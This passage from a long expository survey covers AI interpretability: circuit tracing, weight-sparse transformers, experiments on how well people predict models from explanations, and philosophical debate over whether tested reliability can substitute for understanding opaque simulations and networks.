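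Making a graph simple enough to read removes more information. In one example, reducing a graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58 out of 1. The predictions about interventions are also approximate. When the researchers changed a feature, the imitation and the model responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

The researchers chose case studies in which attention was not the crucial part of the explanation, so the examples show what the method can find when conditions suit it. When Anthropic released software for the method, it described the graphs in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) as partially revealing a model's steps. In a comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's blog post about the two papers, a reader looked forward to tests with more outside checks, such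 as auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and another team has to find it. Such a test would show whether an account of a model can reveal something true that people did not already suspect.

### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that circuits found through an imitation may partly reflect the imitation. They instead trained language models to be easier to explain from the start, setting most weights to zero during training so that each unit had only a few connections. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero.

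The models learned to continue Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything outside it held at its average activity. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely harmed performance on its task.

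One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. Attention then uses the detector's output to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another task was to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or, if the list is nested inside another, with two. Gao and colleagues found that the model estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. This method should work badly for long lists. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, the same as one bracket in 20 tokens, so the model can confuse a long nested list with a short simple one.

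The researchers tested this prediction on the whole model and found that it failed on long nested lists. They could also fool the model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary networks of similar ability failed on long lists too. This is stronger evidence than a successful intervention on a feature that researchers picked because it looked important, since it came from ordinary inputs and the researchers used the account to find errors that surprised them.

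However, Gao and colleagues examined only three tasks in this detail, and each took about a day to analyze. They chose these tasks because the circuits looked simple. They were less sure that they had fully explained the third, which involves remembering what type of data a variable contains. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect to build the most capable models this way.

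Researchers have tried to explain an existing ordinary network by training a sparse model together with mappings that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network's activity, the ordinary network became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

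### How much the accounts cover in 2026

Coverage is hard to compare because researchers measure it against different totals:

| Account | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation in the network that adds modulo 113 | All 12,769 pairs of inputs | About 5 per cent of the variation in the scores |
| Bracket counting in a sparse model | One of 20 chosen tasks | What the same units do in other code |
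| Parallel paths for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku | One prompt and part of two-digit addition | Attention, corrections and discarded features |

An account can explain nearly all of how a network does one task while describing very little of the network. The main components of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the circuit uses only 9. The other 32 presumably matter for other code, which the account doesn't cover.

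Some work in 2026 tried to widen coverage by explaining weights without starting from a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time. The fraction is far lower in ordinary models, the kind people mostly use. Kamath and colleagues extended circuit tracing to attention in 2025, but according to Gao and colleagues, the resulting accounts are usually not simple.

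Other researchers doubt that the approach will succeed. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott call the search for mechanistic explanations of AI a "misguided quest" in a May 2025 commentary cited in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), a paper on making circuits easier to find. The worst-case proofs about circuits don't settle whether the approach will succeed. But Hadad and colleagues found that circuits can fail after tiny changes to the input, which is a reason to distrust explanations that researchers have tested only on samples.

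Gao and colleagues would like to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and then look for the same patterns in more capable ordinary models. Even if this works, they expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people may need automated help to understand them. They also acknowledge that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

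## Experiments on how well people follow transparent models

The researchers who took these networks apart mostly judged their own explanations. Others have given people a model, or an explanation of one, and measured what those people could do with it. These researchers often measure simulatability, which is how well a person can work out a model's output for a given input. A person can do this by carrying out the model's calculation or by predicting the result without going through all the steps. The second method is closer to what philosophers mean by understanding.

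### Working through a model by hand

For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues paid 1,000 people $3.50 each to work through three models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network with three units in each hidden layer. (A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability.) The inputs were meaningless numbers, such as a = −85 and b = −17, so participants couldn't use knowledge of a subject. They followed the tree as a flow chart. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet showing what to multiply and add, with one page for each layer of the network.

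The experimenters then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. Participants could look at their earlier calculations, but the worksheet now had no blanks to fill in. All answers were yes or no, and the change reversed the answer half of the time, so someone guessing would get about half of either kind of question right. The percentages below are for the 930 participants who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried.

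| Model | Original input right | Changed input right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 60 per cent for networks is low, considering that the worksheet spelled out every step. If people who made a mistake still had an even chance of getting the right answer, only about one person in five carried out the network's calculation correctly, compared with just over half for the tree.

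For the changed input, Slack and colleagues could not rule out that people were guessing about the network. Their test was strict, because they multiplied every p-value by 28 to correct for the number of comparisons they had considered. Without this correction, the p-value would have been about 0.03 instead of 0.78, so people may have done better than guessing, but only slightly.

The experimenters also counted the operations each calculation required. At every branch of a tree, the program looks up a number, checks whether the path ends there and makes a comparison. An input that passed through five branches needed 17 operations, and one that passed through ten needed 32. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a single network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose.

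Slack and colleagues suggest that people struggle with models of more than about 100 operations, but only the neural networks were that long, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and model type. The figure also applies to one untrained person with a worksheet, and Prony's human computers managed far longer calculations by dividing the work. Still, a limit near this size is far below the seven million time steps in a long climate simulation.

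### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

The number of operations is a crude measure, because some steps are harder for people than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens. A rule might be that a sleepy alien wants fruit or grains in windy weather. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one that somebody else had made, or say whether a change in the alien's situation would affect whether a recommendation suited it.

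The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the results of the 367 who did well enough on practice questions. They varied the length of the rules, the number of times conditions recurred, and the number of new concepts. A new concept was a combination of conditions that appeared in several rules, sometimes given its own name. The table gives the extra time that each addition took, counting only correct answers.

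| Addition | Extra time, recipes | Extra time, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more line of rules | 1.0 second | 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in the conclusions | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings, but repetition had no significant effect in either. Length had a significant effect in only one setting, which was the recipes according to the article's text but the medicines judging by its table of results. None of these additions significantly affected accuracy, probably because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

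People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules repeated the conditions. This is surprising, since a good intermediate concept can make a system much easier to understand, as "unit A counts the ones" does for the exclusive-or network. Lage and colleagues suggest that people were slower because they had to find two lines instead of one. Concepts are also useful largely because they can be reused, as when a physicist learns what invariant mass is and then uses it for years, but here every question was about a different alien with different rules.

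People usually took longest on questions about a changed situation, and they got more of them wrong than when they only had to work out a recommendation. Lage and colleagues think people probably worked through the rules for the original situation first. If so, they may have answered by working through the rules twice, without any insight into how the rules worked.

### Predicting a model, following it and noticing its mistakes

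People usually want to understand a model so that they can use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a transparent model helps them do so, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a model. The simplest version used only two features and a formula that fits on one line:

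price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, this gives $840,000. Another version used eight features, including the distance to the subway and the number of days on the market. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the model's predictions. The rounded predictions were the same for everyone, except for one test apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. The first two experiments also included a group that had no model.

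Participants first guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-feature formula came much closer than the others, by about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment, as estimated from the test statistic and group sizes. But those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula. Eight multiplications are probably too many to do in one's head, while people without a formula could estimate from the ten examples they had seen.

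Next, participants saw the model's prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments, so they would have done better to copy it. In all three experiments that made the comparison, people who saw the simple formula did not follow the model significantly more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its formula. They did report slightly more confidence in their model in the first experiment.

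The most surprising results concern mistakes. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the formula prices at $1,516,000. An invented apartment has no true price, but people without a model put it much lower. Participants who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated figure than participants who could not. The difference was small to moderate, between about 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, and it did not appear in every experiment:

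| Experiment | People | What was different | Did seeing the formula make people correct the error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guess about the model's prediction, and a warning for half of the people | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

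### Why a visible formula can hide an error

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a display full of numbers distracts people, so they don't notice that the apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people could still see their guess about the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate. People who knew the simple formula would have guessed about $1.5 million and started from there. People without a formula guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

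The third experiment fits both explanations. People had looked at each apartment and named a price before the researchers mentioned a model, so they had a chance to notice the bathrooms, and the price they had in mind was their own. The fourth experiment was meant to separate the two explanations. It didn't ask people to guess the model's prediction, which removed that source of anchoring, but people who saw the formula still did worse. The effect disappeared for this apartment when the researchers added a message in red saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

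For a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, the message reduced the effect but may not have removed it. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant, but with about 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Lack of attention is therefore a good explanation of the result for the first apartment and a plausible one for the second.

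Participants who could see the formula had all the information they needed to find the error, since the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. They were better than the other participants at predicting what the model would do. But to notice that the model was wrong, they also had to think about the apartments themselves, and the formula seems to have distracted them from doing so.

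### Explaining a network from the outside

A person can read a formula with two features, but not the weights of a large network. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain a network's individual outputs without fully describing its workings. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether such explanations help people predict what a network will do. Their 32 participants, all students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 answers in total. One set of networks classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

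In one test, students studied 16 examples of a network's behaviour and predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other test, they saw an input and the network's output, and predicted the output for an altered version of that input, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers chose inputs on which the network was wrong as often as it was right, so students could not succeed just by working out the correct answer. Before seeing explanations, students predicted the network's output correctly about 70 per cent of the time for new inputs and 63 per cent for altered ones.

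| Method | What it shows | Change, new inputs | Change, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for a few features, from a simple model that imitates the network near this input | +5.7 points | +5.3 points |
| Anchor | A condition under which the output will very probably stay the same | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | A similar example and the features that make it similar | −2.6 | +9.5 |
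| Decision boundary | A series of small edits that reverses the output | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | A combination of the other four | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The margins of error are about 8 to 12 points, so only the 9.5-point gain for prototypes is statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal divided the results by type of data, LIME improved predictions about income by 11.3 points, which was also significant. They made 20 such comparisons, so about one could easily have reached significance by chance. Practice might also explain part of any gain, since no group took the test twice without explanations. The results rule out very large benefits for most of the other methods, but smaller benefits remain possible.

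One of their examples shows how an explanation can be correct and still not help. A network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for this output. The altered sentence had "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other changed words. The network classified it as negative, but the explanation didn't help predict this because its condition no longer applied.

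The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the network had given its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better when they had rated an explanation highly. For film reviews, they estimated that a rating one point higher on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The composite explanations were among the highest rated, but they did not clearly improve predictions.

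Some students said they had trouble remembering the examples by the time they had to make predictions. A later study, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), reduced this problem by alternating between training and test questions. It also cites an earlier experiment in which highlighting parts of a picture did not help people predict a program's answers to questions about it.

### Explanations that language models write

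A language model can explain its own answers in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to read than a list of weights. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested such explanations on 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with an answer from OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, then predicted its answer to a changed version of the question, first without its explanation and then with it.

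The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. That is about 15 more correct predictions in 700, with 100 questions of each of seven kinds. A difference this small could be due to chance. Hong and Roth write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people, but accuracy did not improve for two of the seven kinds of question. One volunteer read GPT-4's comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's next answer.

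The study used different models, explanations and questions from Hase and Bansal's, so it is not a replication. But both found that explanations help people's predictions only a little, and that people's impressions are a poor guide to how much the explanations help. The experiments on worksheets, rules and apartment prices are less likely to go out of date as language models improve, because their results depend mostly on human arithmetic and attention.

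Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask another language model to make the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defends a version of this, in which a second model learns to predict the first with the help of explanations. It relies on earlier work in which scores of this kind correlated with people's judgments of how useful explanations were. Hase and Bansal's results are a reason for caution, because people's judgments did not predict how well they could predict the model.

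Hong and Roth directly compared language models with people as predictors. Explanations improved the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 for people. On the questions that people answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that language models can make predictions without using the explanations. In that case, their accuracy is weak evidence of whether an explanation is good.

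Even for language models, the benefit is not reliable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models of very different abilities to predict how two other models would respond to altered prompts. The two models' ordinary explanations did not help the predictors. After training to give better explanations, the two models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, but these were often wrong. The new explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones.

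### Repeating a calculation and predicting a change

These experiments don't all measure the same thing. Filling in Slack and colleagues' worksheet takes only arithmetic, like the work of Prony's computers. Correct answers to questions about changed inputs are better evidence of understanding, since two of the abilities on Hills's list concern what would happen under changed conditions.

These experiments are good evidence that people follow a model only if participants can't get the answer in some other way. They could execute the whole model again, as Lage and colleagues' participants may have done. Slack and colleagues made this difficult by leaving out the blanks, and their participants spent much less time on the changed input than on the original one. Participants could also assume that nothing will change. When Hong and Roth altered only a word such as "all" or "some", people were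 right 82 per cent of the time before reading any explanation, and many of them expected the same answer as before. Slack and colleagues, like Hase and Bansal, prevented this by choosing changes that reversed the output half of the time.

People who have practiced with a model can also seem to understand it until an unfamiliar case comes up, as with the coffee simulation. The apartment with three bathrooms was such a case, and people who hadn't seen the formula expected the model to give a lower price than it did. Seeing the formula helped people predict the model's price, even though it made them worse at judging what the apartment was worth.

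### People who work with a model for years

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were lay people or students, and they spent minutes or at most a few hours with a model they had never seen before. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that data scientists and subject-matter experts might behave differently. Hong and Roth likewise warn that their results may not apply to people with other levels of expertise. The explanations were also much simpler than those from circuit tracing, which take training to read.

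Several of the experiments deliberately kept participants from using outside knowledge, which experts rely on most. Slack and colleagues used meaningless numbers, and Lage and colleagues asked about aliens. This makes the comparison between participants fair. But the climate scientists who traced an error to their model's clouds relied on such knowledge. They also chose which runs to do, whereas participants in these studies had to answer the questions they were given.

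People may be able to learn quickly from a simple model. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Participants who had seen the two-feature formula with earlier apartments soon gave estimates closer to the model's than the others did. They had apparently begun to use its values for bathrooms and square feet in their own estimates. With more time, using these values might help them predict the model even better, but it could also lead them to repeat its mistakes.

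The researchers knew the model far better than any participant. They noticed from its formula that the model would overprice extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartments that it got wrong. Participants in two of the groups could see the same formula, but they had only a few minutes and no particular reason to look for its weak points.

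## Whether tested reliability can stand in for understanding

The people who estimated apartment prices would have done better on ordinary apartments if they had copied the model's estimates, whether or not they understood its formula. Scientists could likewise rely on a simulation or network because it has a good record. If this is reasonable, opacity matters less than it seems.

### Trusting a process without inspecting it

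Durán and Formanek defend this approach for simulations in reply to a sceptical argument. The argument is that people are justified in believing a result only if they can survey the steps behind it, and nobody can survey the steps of a climate simulation, so nobody is justified in believing its results. Durán and Formanek accept that nobody can survey the steps, but deny that justification requires surveying them.

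Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, an unreliable espresso machine may make one good cup by luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too. Likewise, according to computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time.

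On Goldman's theory, the person doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this ignores the great effort scientists put into testing their methods. They add that anyone who appeals to a test must have reasons to trust it. Suppose someone runs Schelling's segregation model from random starting positions, but the program that supplies the random numbers is faulty. The results are worthless even if the rest of the code is perfect. So the random numbers need a test too, and that test may rely on mathematics or on other programs. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends.

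They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

| Source | What scientists do |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check that the program solves its equations, and compare its results with measurements |
| Robustness analysis | Find out whether differently built models give the same result |
| History of use | Choose techniques that have worked before and avoid those that have failed |
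| Expert judgement | Choose the model's assumptions and say which results would be credible |

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger than expert judgement, which can be idiosyncratic, but they have no way to measure how much each source contributes.

Durán and Formanek's example of robustness analysis is a study by Ajelli and colleagues, who compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts. The other divided the population into grid cells connected by travel and left out most of the detail about who meets whom. Both simulations put the peak of the epidemic at nearly the same time, although in the second, 5 to 10 per cent more of the population fell ill. Durán and Formanek conclude that researchers have good reason to believe the timing. However, both simulations used the same initial conditions, so their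 agreement couldn't reveal a mistake in those conditions.

### What a good record can miss

A record of success is weaker evidence of reliability than it may appear. A program that is wrong 3 per cent of the time will pass 100 independent tests in a row about once in 20 attempts, so a perfect score on 100 tests doesn't rule out an error rate of a few per cent. The record may also be of little use if new cases don't resemble the tested ones. Durán and Formanek themselves warn that a method that has succeeded in one field may be unreliable in another.

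The tuned coffee simulation shows how this can happen. Its modeller kept one-minute steps and lowered the cooling rate from 0.1 to 0.095, which cancelled the error from the steps. The correction works for any starting temperature and any room temperature, so the program could pass thousands of tests with real cups. If a fan then makes the coffee cool four times as fast, the modeller multiplies her rate by four to get 0.38. The program now puts the coffee at 46.9 degrees after two minutes, while the real cup is at 51.5.

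The tests with real cups didn't show that the program solved its equation correctly. Verification would have exposed the problem, because the results change noticeably when the modeller shortens the steps. According to Durán and Formanek, the philosopher Margaret Morrison considers validation more important than verification, but the coffee example suggests that scientists who want to use a program under new conditions need both.

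Validation also requires data. Durán and Formanek say that data are scarce in climate science, so the justification for climate simulations comes largely from expert knowledge. They deny that this means accepting weaker standards. But they also call expert knowledge on its own a rather weak source of justification for most simulations, so their theory seems to offer the least support for simulations whose results are hardest to check.

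Scientists can be justified in trusting a reliable simulation without understanding why it produced its results. Computational reliabilism isn't meant to tell them what would have made the sea in the climate model HadCM3 rise less. Durán and Formanek describe their aim as a "peaceful coexistence" between opacity and knowledge, in which the simulation remains as opaque as before.

### Testing a trained network

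Durán and Formanek think that much of their theory applies to other uses of computers, if there are suitable ways to establish reliability. Some of these ways work less well for trained networks. Engineers can verify the training code and the network's arithmetic, but in many tasks nobody has an equation for the pattern the network is supposed to find, so there is no correct solution to compare the network's output with. Experts can judge whether an output is plausible, but they can't vouch for assumptions that nobody chose.

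Robustness analysis is also harder to apply to neural networks. Scientists first look for a result that different models share, then for a common structure that produces it. Networks that add modulo 59 all give the same answers, but some use the Clock method and others use the Pizza method. Their agreement is evidence that the answers are correct, but not that the networks share a method.

That leaves validation, which can be very strong. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025) describes a study in which Weyn and colleagues trained 32 networks to forecast the weather. The networks predicted four variables, including temperature, over the whole globe from two earlier states and some data on topography and sunlight. The researchers used almost no meteorological knowledge to build the networks, but the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model.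 Later networks have done better than such models. Weather forecasting is close to an ideal case for reliabilism because forecasts can be tested every day under realistic conditions.

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) is more demanding: he grants that a network's accuracy on examples it was not trained on is evidence for its outputs, but says that such evidence typically falls short of what most disciplines require. He adds that nobody has established another way to show that a network is reliable without looking at how it works. This standard seems too strict for weather forecasts, which people judge mainly by how often they are right. It is more plausible for a medical diagnosis, since a doctor may have to explain why she made this decision and not another.

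### Understanding a phenomenon through an opaque model

Scientists often want to know why something happens as well as what will happen. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that they can learn why from a model they don't fully understand. In her view, the usual obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

She begins with Schelling's segregation model, which is easy to understand and shows that mild preferences could produce segregated neighbourhoods. But this is only a possible explanation. If all actual segregation came from institutional racism, the model would explain none of it, however transparent it was. To find out whether it explained any, people who already understood the model needed to know more about real cities. Researchers did not test it against them until many years later, when they found some limited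 evidence that preferences do play a part.

Sullivan also points out that many details of a program make no difference to what people can learn from it. A program can calculate 7! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 7) by starting at 1 and multiplying upwards. It can also start at 7 and set that number aside until it has worked out 6!, which it does in the same way. The result is 5,040 either way, and a climate scientist whose model uses the number doesn't need to know which method produced it.

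She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

| Network | Task | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Patient | Predict diseases from medical records | Partial |
| Melanoma classifier | Identify skin cancer in photographs | Extensive |
| Face classifier | Identify sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Very weak |

Researchers at Mount Sinai trained Deep Patient on the records of more than 700,000 patients and tested its predictions of 78 diseases on about 76,000. It was more accurate than competing models, even for schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. But it had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of these tests did not help identify who would develop it. Sullivan infers that the network was partly tracking doctors'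 decisions to order tests, which do not cause disease.

Dermatologists already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so Sullivan thinks the melanoma classifier can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The face classifier was also accurate. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a heterosexual man, it correctly identified the gay man 91 per cent of the time, and for women the figure was 83 per cent. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones affect both sexual orientation and face shape. But they acknowledged that the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones.

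Sullivan concludes that the link makes the difference, since the three networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding. The comparison shows that the link matters, but it can't rule out that opacity matters too, because opacity doesn't vary among the networks. Testing whether opacity matters would require comparing models that have equally good links but differ in opacity.

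Judging the link may also require some knowledge of the network. The face classifier had learned to use grooming, and knowing this is a large part of the reason to doubt the link. Sullivan allows for this to some extent. She recommends saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output and can reveal, for example, that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. She also grants that people can learn very little from a model if they know only its inputs and outputs. She therefore accepts that opacity can matter, and claims only that people can do without the lower-level details.

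### How a network works and what it has learned

Boge disagrees with Sullivan about how much of the problem remains. He distinguishes two things that people may not understand about a network: how it learns and operates, and what it has found in the data. Two studies of small networks show that researchers can investigate one without the other. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how the information in each layer changed during training, and their analysis did not depend on what the inputs stood for. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek did not examine a network's layers or training, but still found that it relied on a particle's mass.

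People who know how a network learns may still not know what it has learned, and Boge thinks this ignorance is the main threat to understanding the world. It hardly arises for simulations, because scientists begin with a description of what they want to simulate. With a network, they have to work out afterwards what connects the result to processes in the world.

Researchers can interpret a network's results most easily when they already have the right concepts. If they label the training examples, for instance, they have at least decided which differences interest them. A network that groups data without labels might pick out traces of a kind of particle for which physicists have no concept yet. The physicists could then have a discovery that they can't explain, even if they know exactly how the network was trained.

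Reducing one kind of ignorance sometimes reduces the other. When Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network added, they also discovered that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. This is still compatible with Boge's view that progress on one question need not bring progress on the other.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, gives a further reason not to assume that a network's parts describe parts of the world. He compares networks to lattice gas automata, programs that reproduce the large-scale flow of a fluid by applying simple rules on a grid. Someone who took the grid for a detailed picture of a fluid would draw false conclusions about what fluids are made of. Similarly, assigning a meaning to each unit in a network may give a false picture of the phenomenon being modeled if no independent evidence supports those meanings.

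### When a prediction comes with an explanation

Beisbart tries to settle the dispute by specifying more exactly what scientists are supposed to understand. He imagines a scientist who can train a network and interpret its inputs and outputs but knows nothing about what it does in between. If the network correctly predicts a thunderstorm, does she understand why the storm occurs?

He collects five conditions from existing theories of understanding. She must have an explanation, and it must be at least largely correct. She must accept it, be justified in accepting it, and be able to use it to work out what would happen in other circumstances. To see whether the network gives her an explanation, he writes its prediction as an argument:

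1. Temperature, air pressure and the other inputs have certain values now.
2. The later weather depends on these values in the way the network's function specifies.
3. Therefore, there will be a thunderstorm.

A good record of predictions is a reason to believe the second premise. But this premise doesn't state a known law of nature or identify a cause or mechanism, so the argument is not obviously an explanation. The premise might break down into several statements that do explain the storm, but the scientist can't tell without learning more about the network. A conventional weather simulation is different because its programmers built in the equations of fluid motion, which are laws that also explain many other things.

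This advantage of simulations is limited, because scientists can know all the laws in a model like HadCM3 and still lack the ability that Beisbart's last condition requires.

Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system, then searched for a simple formula that matched its internal calculations. They recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But they had designed the network so that certain parts would represent forces between pairs of bodies, and they had built in two of Newton's laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The result is still an achievement, since the network had to find the strength of many forces acting at once, but the researchers could recognise the explanation because they already knew most of it.

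Beisbart considers whether predictive success alone could show that a network contains an explanation. If a network made correct predictions in an extremely broad range of cases, it would be hard to believe that the network had missed the relevant laws or causes. He doesn't object to this reasoning in principle, but thinks that present networks succeed in too narrow a range of cases, so they may be picking up correlations. Even if the reasoning worked, it would show only that there was an explanation somewhere in the network. The scientist still wouldn't know what the explanation was, just as someone can trust that a friend knows where a party is without knowing the location herself.

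She could also run the network many times until she had a good sense of what leads to a storm. Beisbart grants that this would give her some understanding of how things in the atmosphere are connected. But he denies that she would understand why the storm occurred, because her expectations would not rest on an explanation she knew.

### Learning about causes from many runs

Beisbart is more optimistic about scientists who compare many runs of a model. In a study by Knüsel and Baumberger, a model learned from data how various influences on the Earth's energy balance affect its temperature. It reproduced the observed warming only when they included the human influences, which suggests that human activity is at least part of the cause. Their model was a group of decision trees, but Beisbart thinks a neural network could produce similar results.

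Changing a model's input and observing its output can identify a cause only if the model gets the dependence right and the input isn't a proxy for a cause missing from the data. Suppose a network has learned to predict storms from barometer readings alone. Changing the reading in its input will change the forecast, but moving the needle of a real barometer won't cause a storm. The reading is useful only because it depends on air pressure, which the network never received as a separate input. Researchers must already know a good deal about the phenomenon to rule out such mistakes, and even if they succeed, they will have identified one cause but not how it acts.

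Beisbart agrees with Sullivan that scientists can learn something about causes without knowing in detail how a network works. But he objects that good evidence for the link isn't enough for an explanation. Even if Deep Patient tracked the correlations between records and diseases perfectly, doctors would not know why a particular patient had fallen ill. They would at least have to find out which parts of the record had produced the prediction. Beisbart disagrees less with Boge. He thinks a network's weights may contain explanatory information even though nobody gave them a meaning, but that people have to find this information and show that the network uses it.

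### Finding a hypothesis and establishing it

Duede thinks that philosophers have exaggerated the problem of opacity because they haven't looked closely enough at how scientists use networks. He relies on an old distinction between discovery, which is coming up with an idea, and justification, which is showing that it is correct. If scientists present a network's output as a finding, they have to justify it, and opacity makes that harder. If they only use the network to find a promising idea, they can justify the idea by other means.

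One of his cases comes from mathematics. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians classify knots by quantities that do not change when one bends the loop without cutting it. Some are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others describe the geometry of the space around the knot. In 2021, Davies and colleagues used a neural network to look for a connection between the two kinds.

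They trained the network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric quantities. It was right about 78 per cent of the time on knots outside its training data, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so the signature and the geometric quantities were probably connected. They then calculated how strongly the network's loss depended on each quantity. It depended most on three: the longitudinal translation λ, and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ.

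The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. For the figure-eight knot, for example, λ/μ has no real part, so the slope is 0, and so is the signature. They conjectured that the slope is always close to twice the signature, with a gap that grows at most in proportion to the volume of the space around the knot, apart from a constant. Large samples of knots supported this, but it was false, and they managed to construct counterexamples. They then proved a corrected version,

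|2σ − slope| ≤ c × vol / inj³,

where σ is the signature, vol is the volume, c is a constant, and inj is a number that is small when the space contains very short loops.

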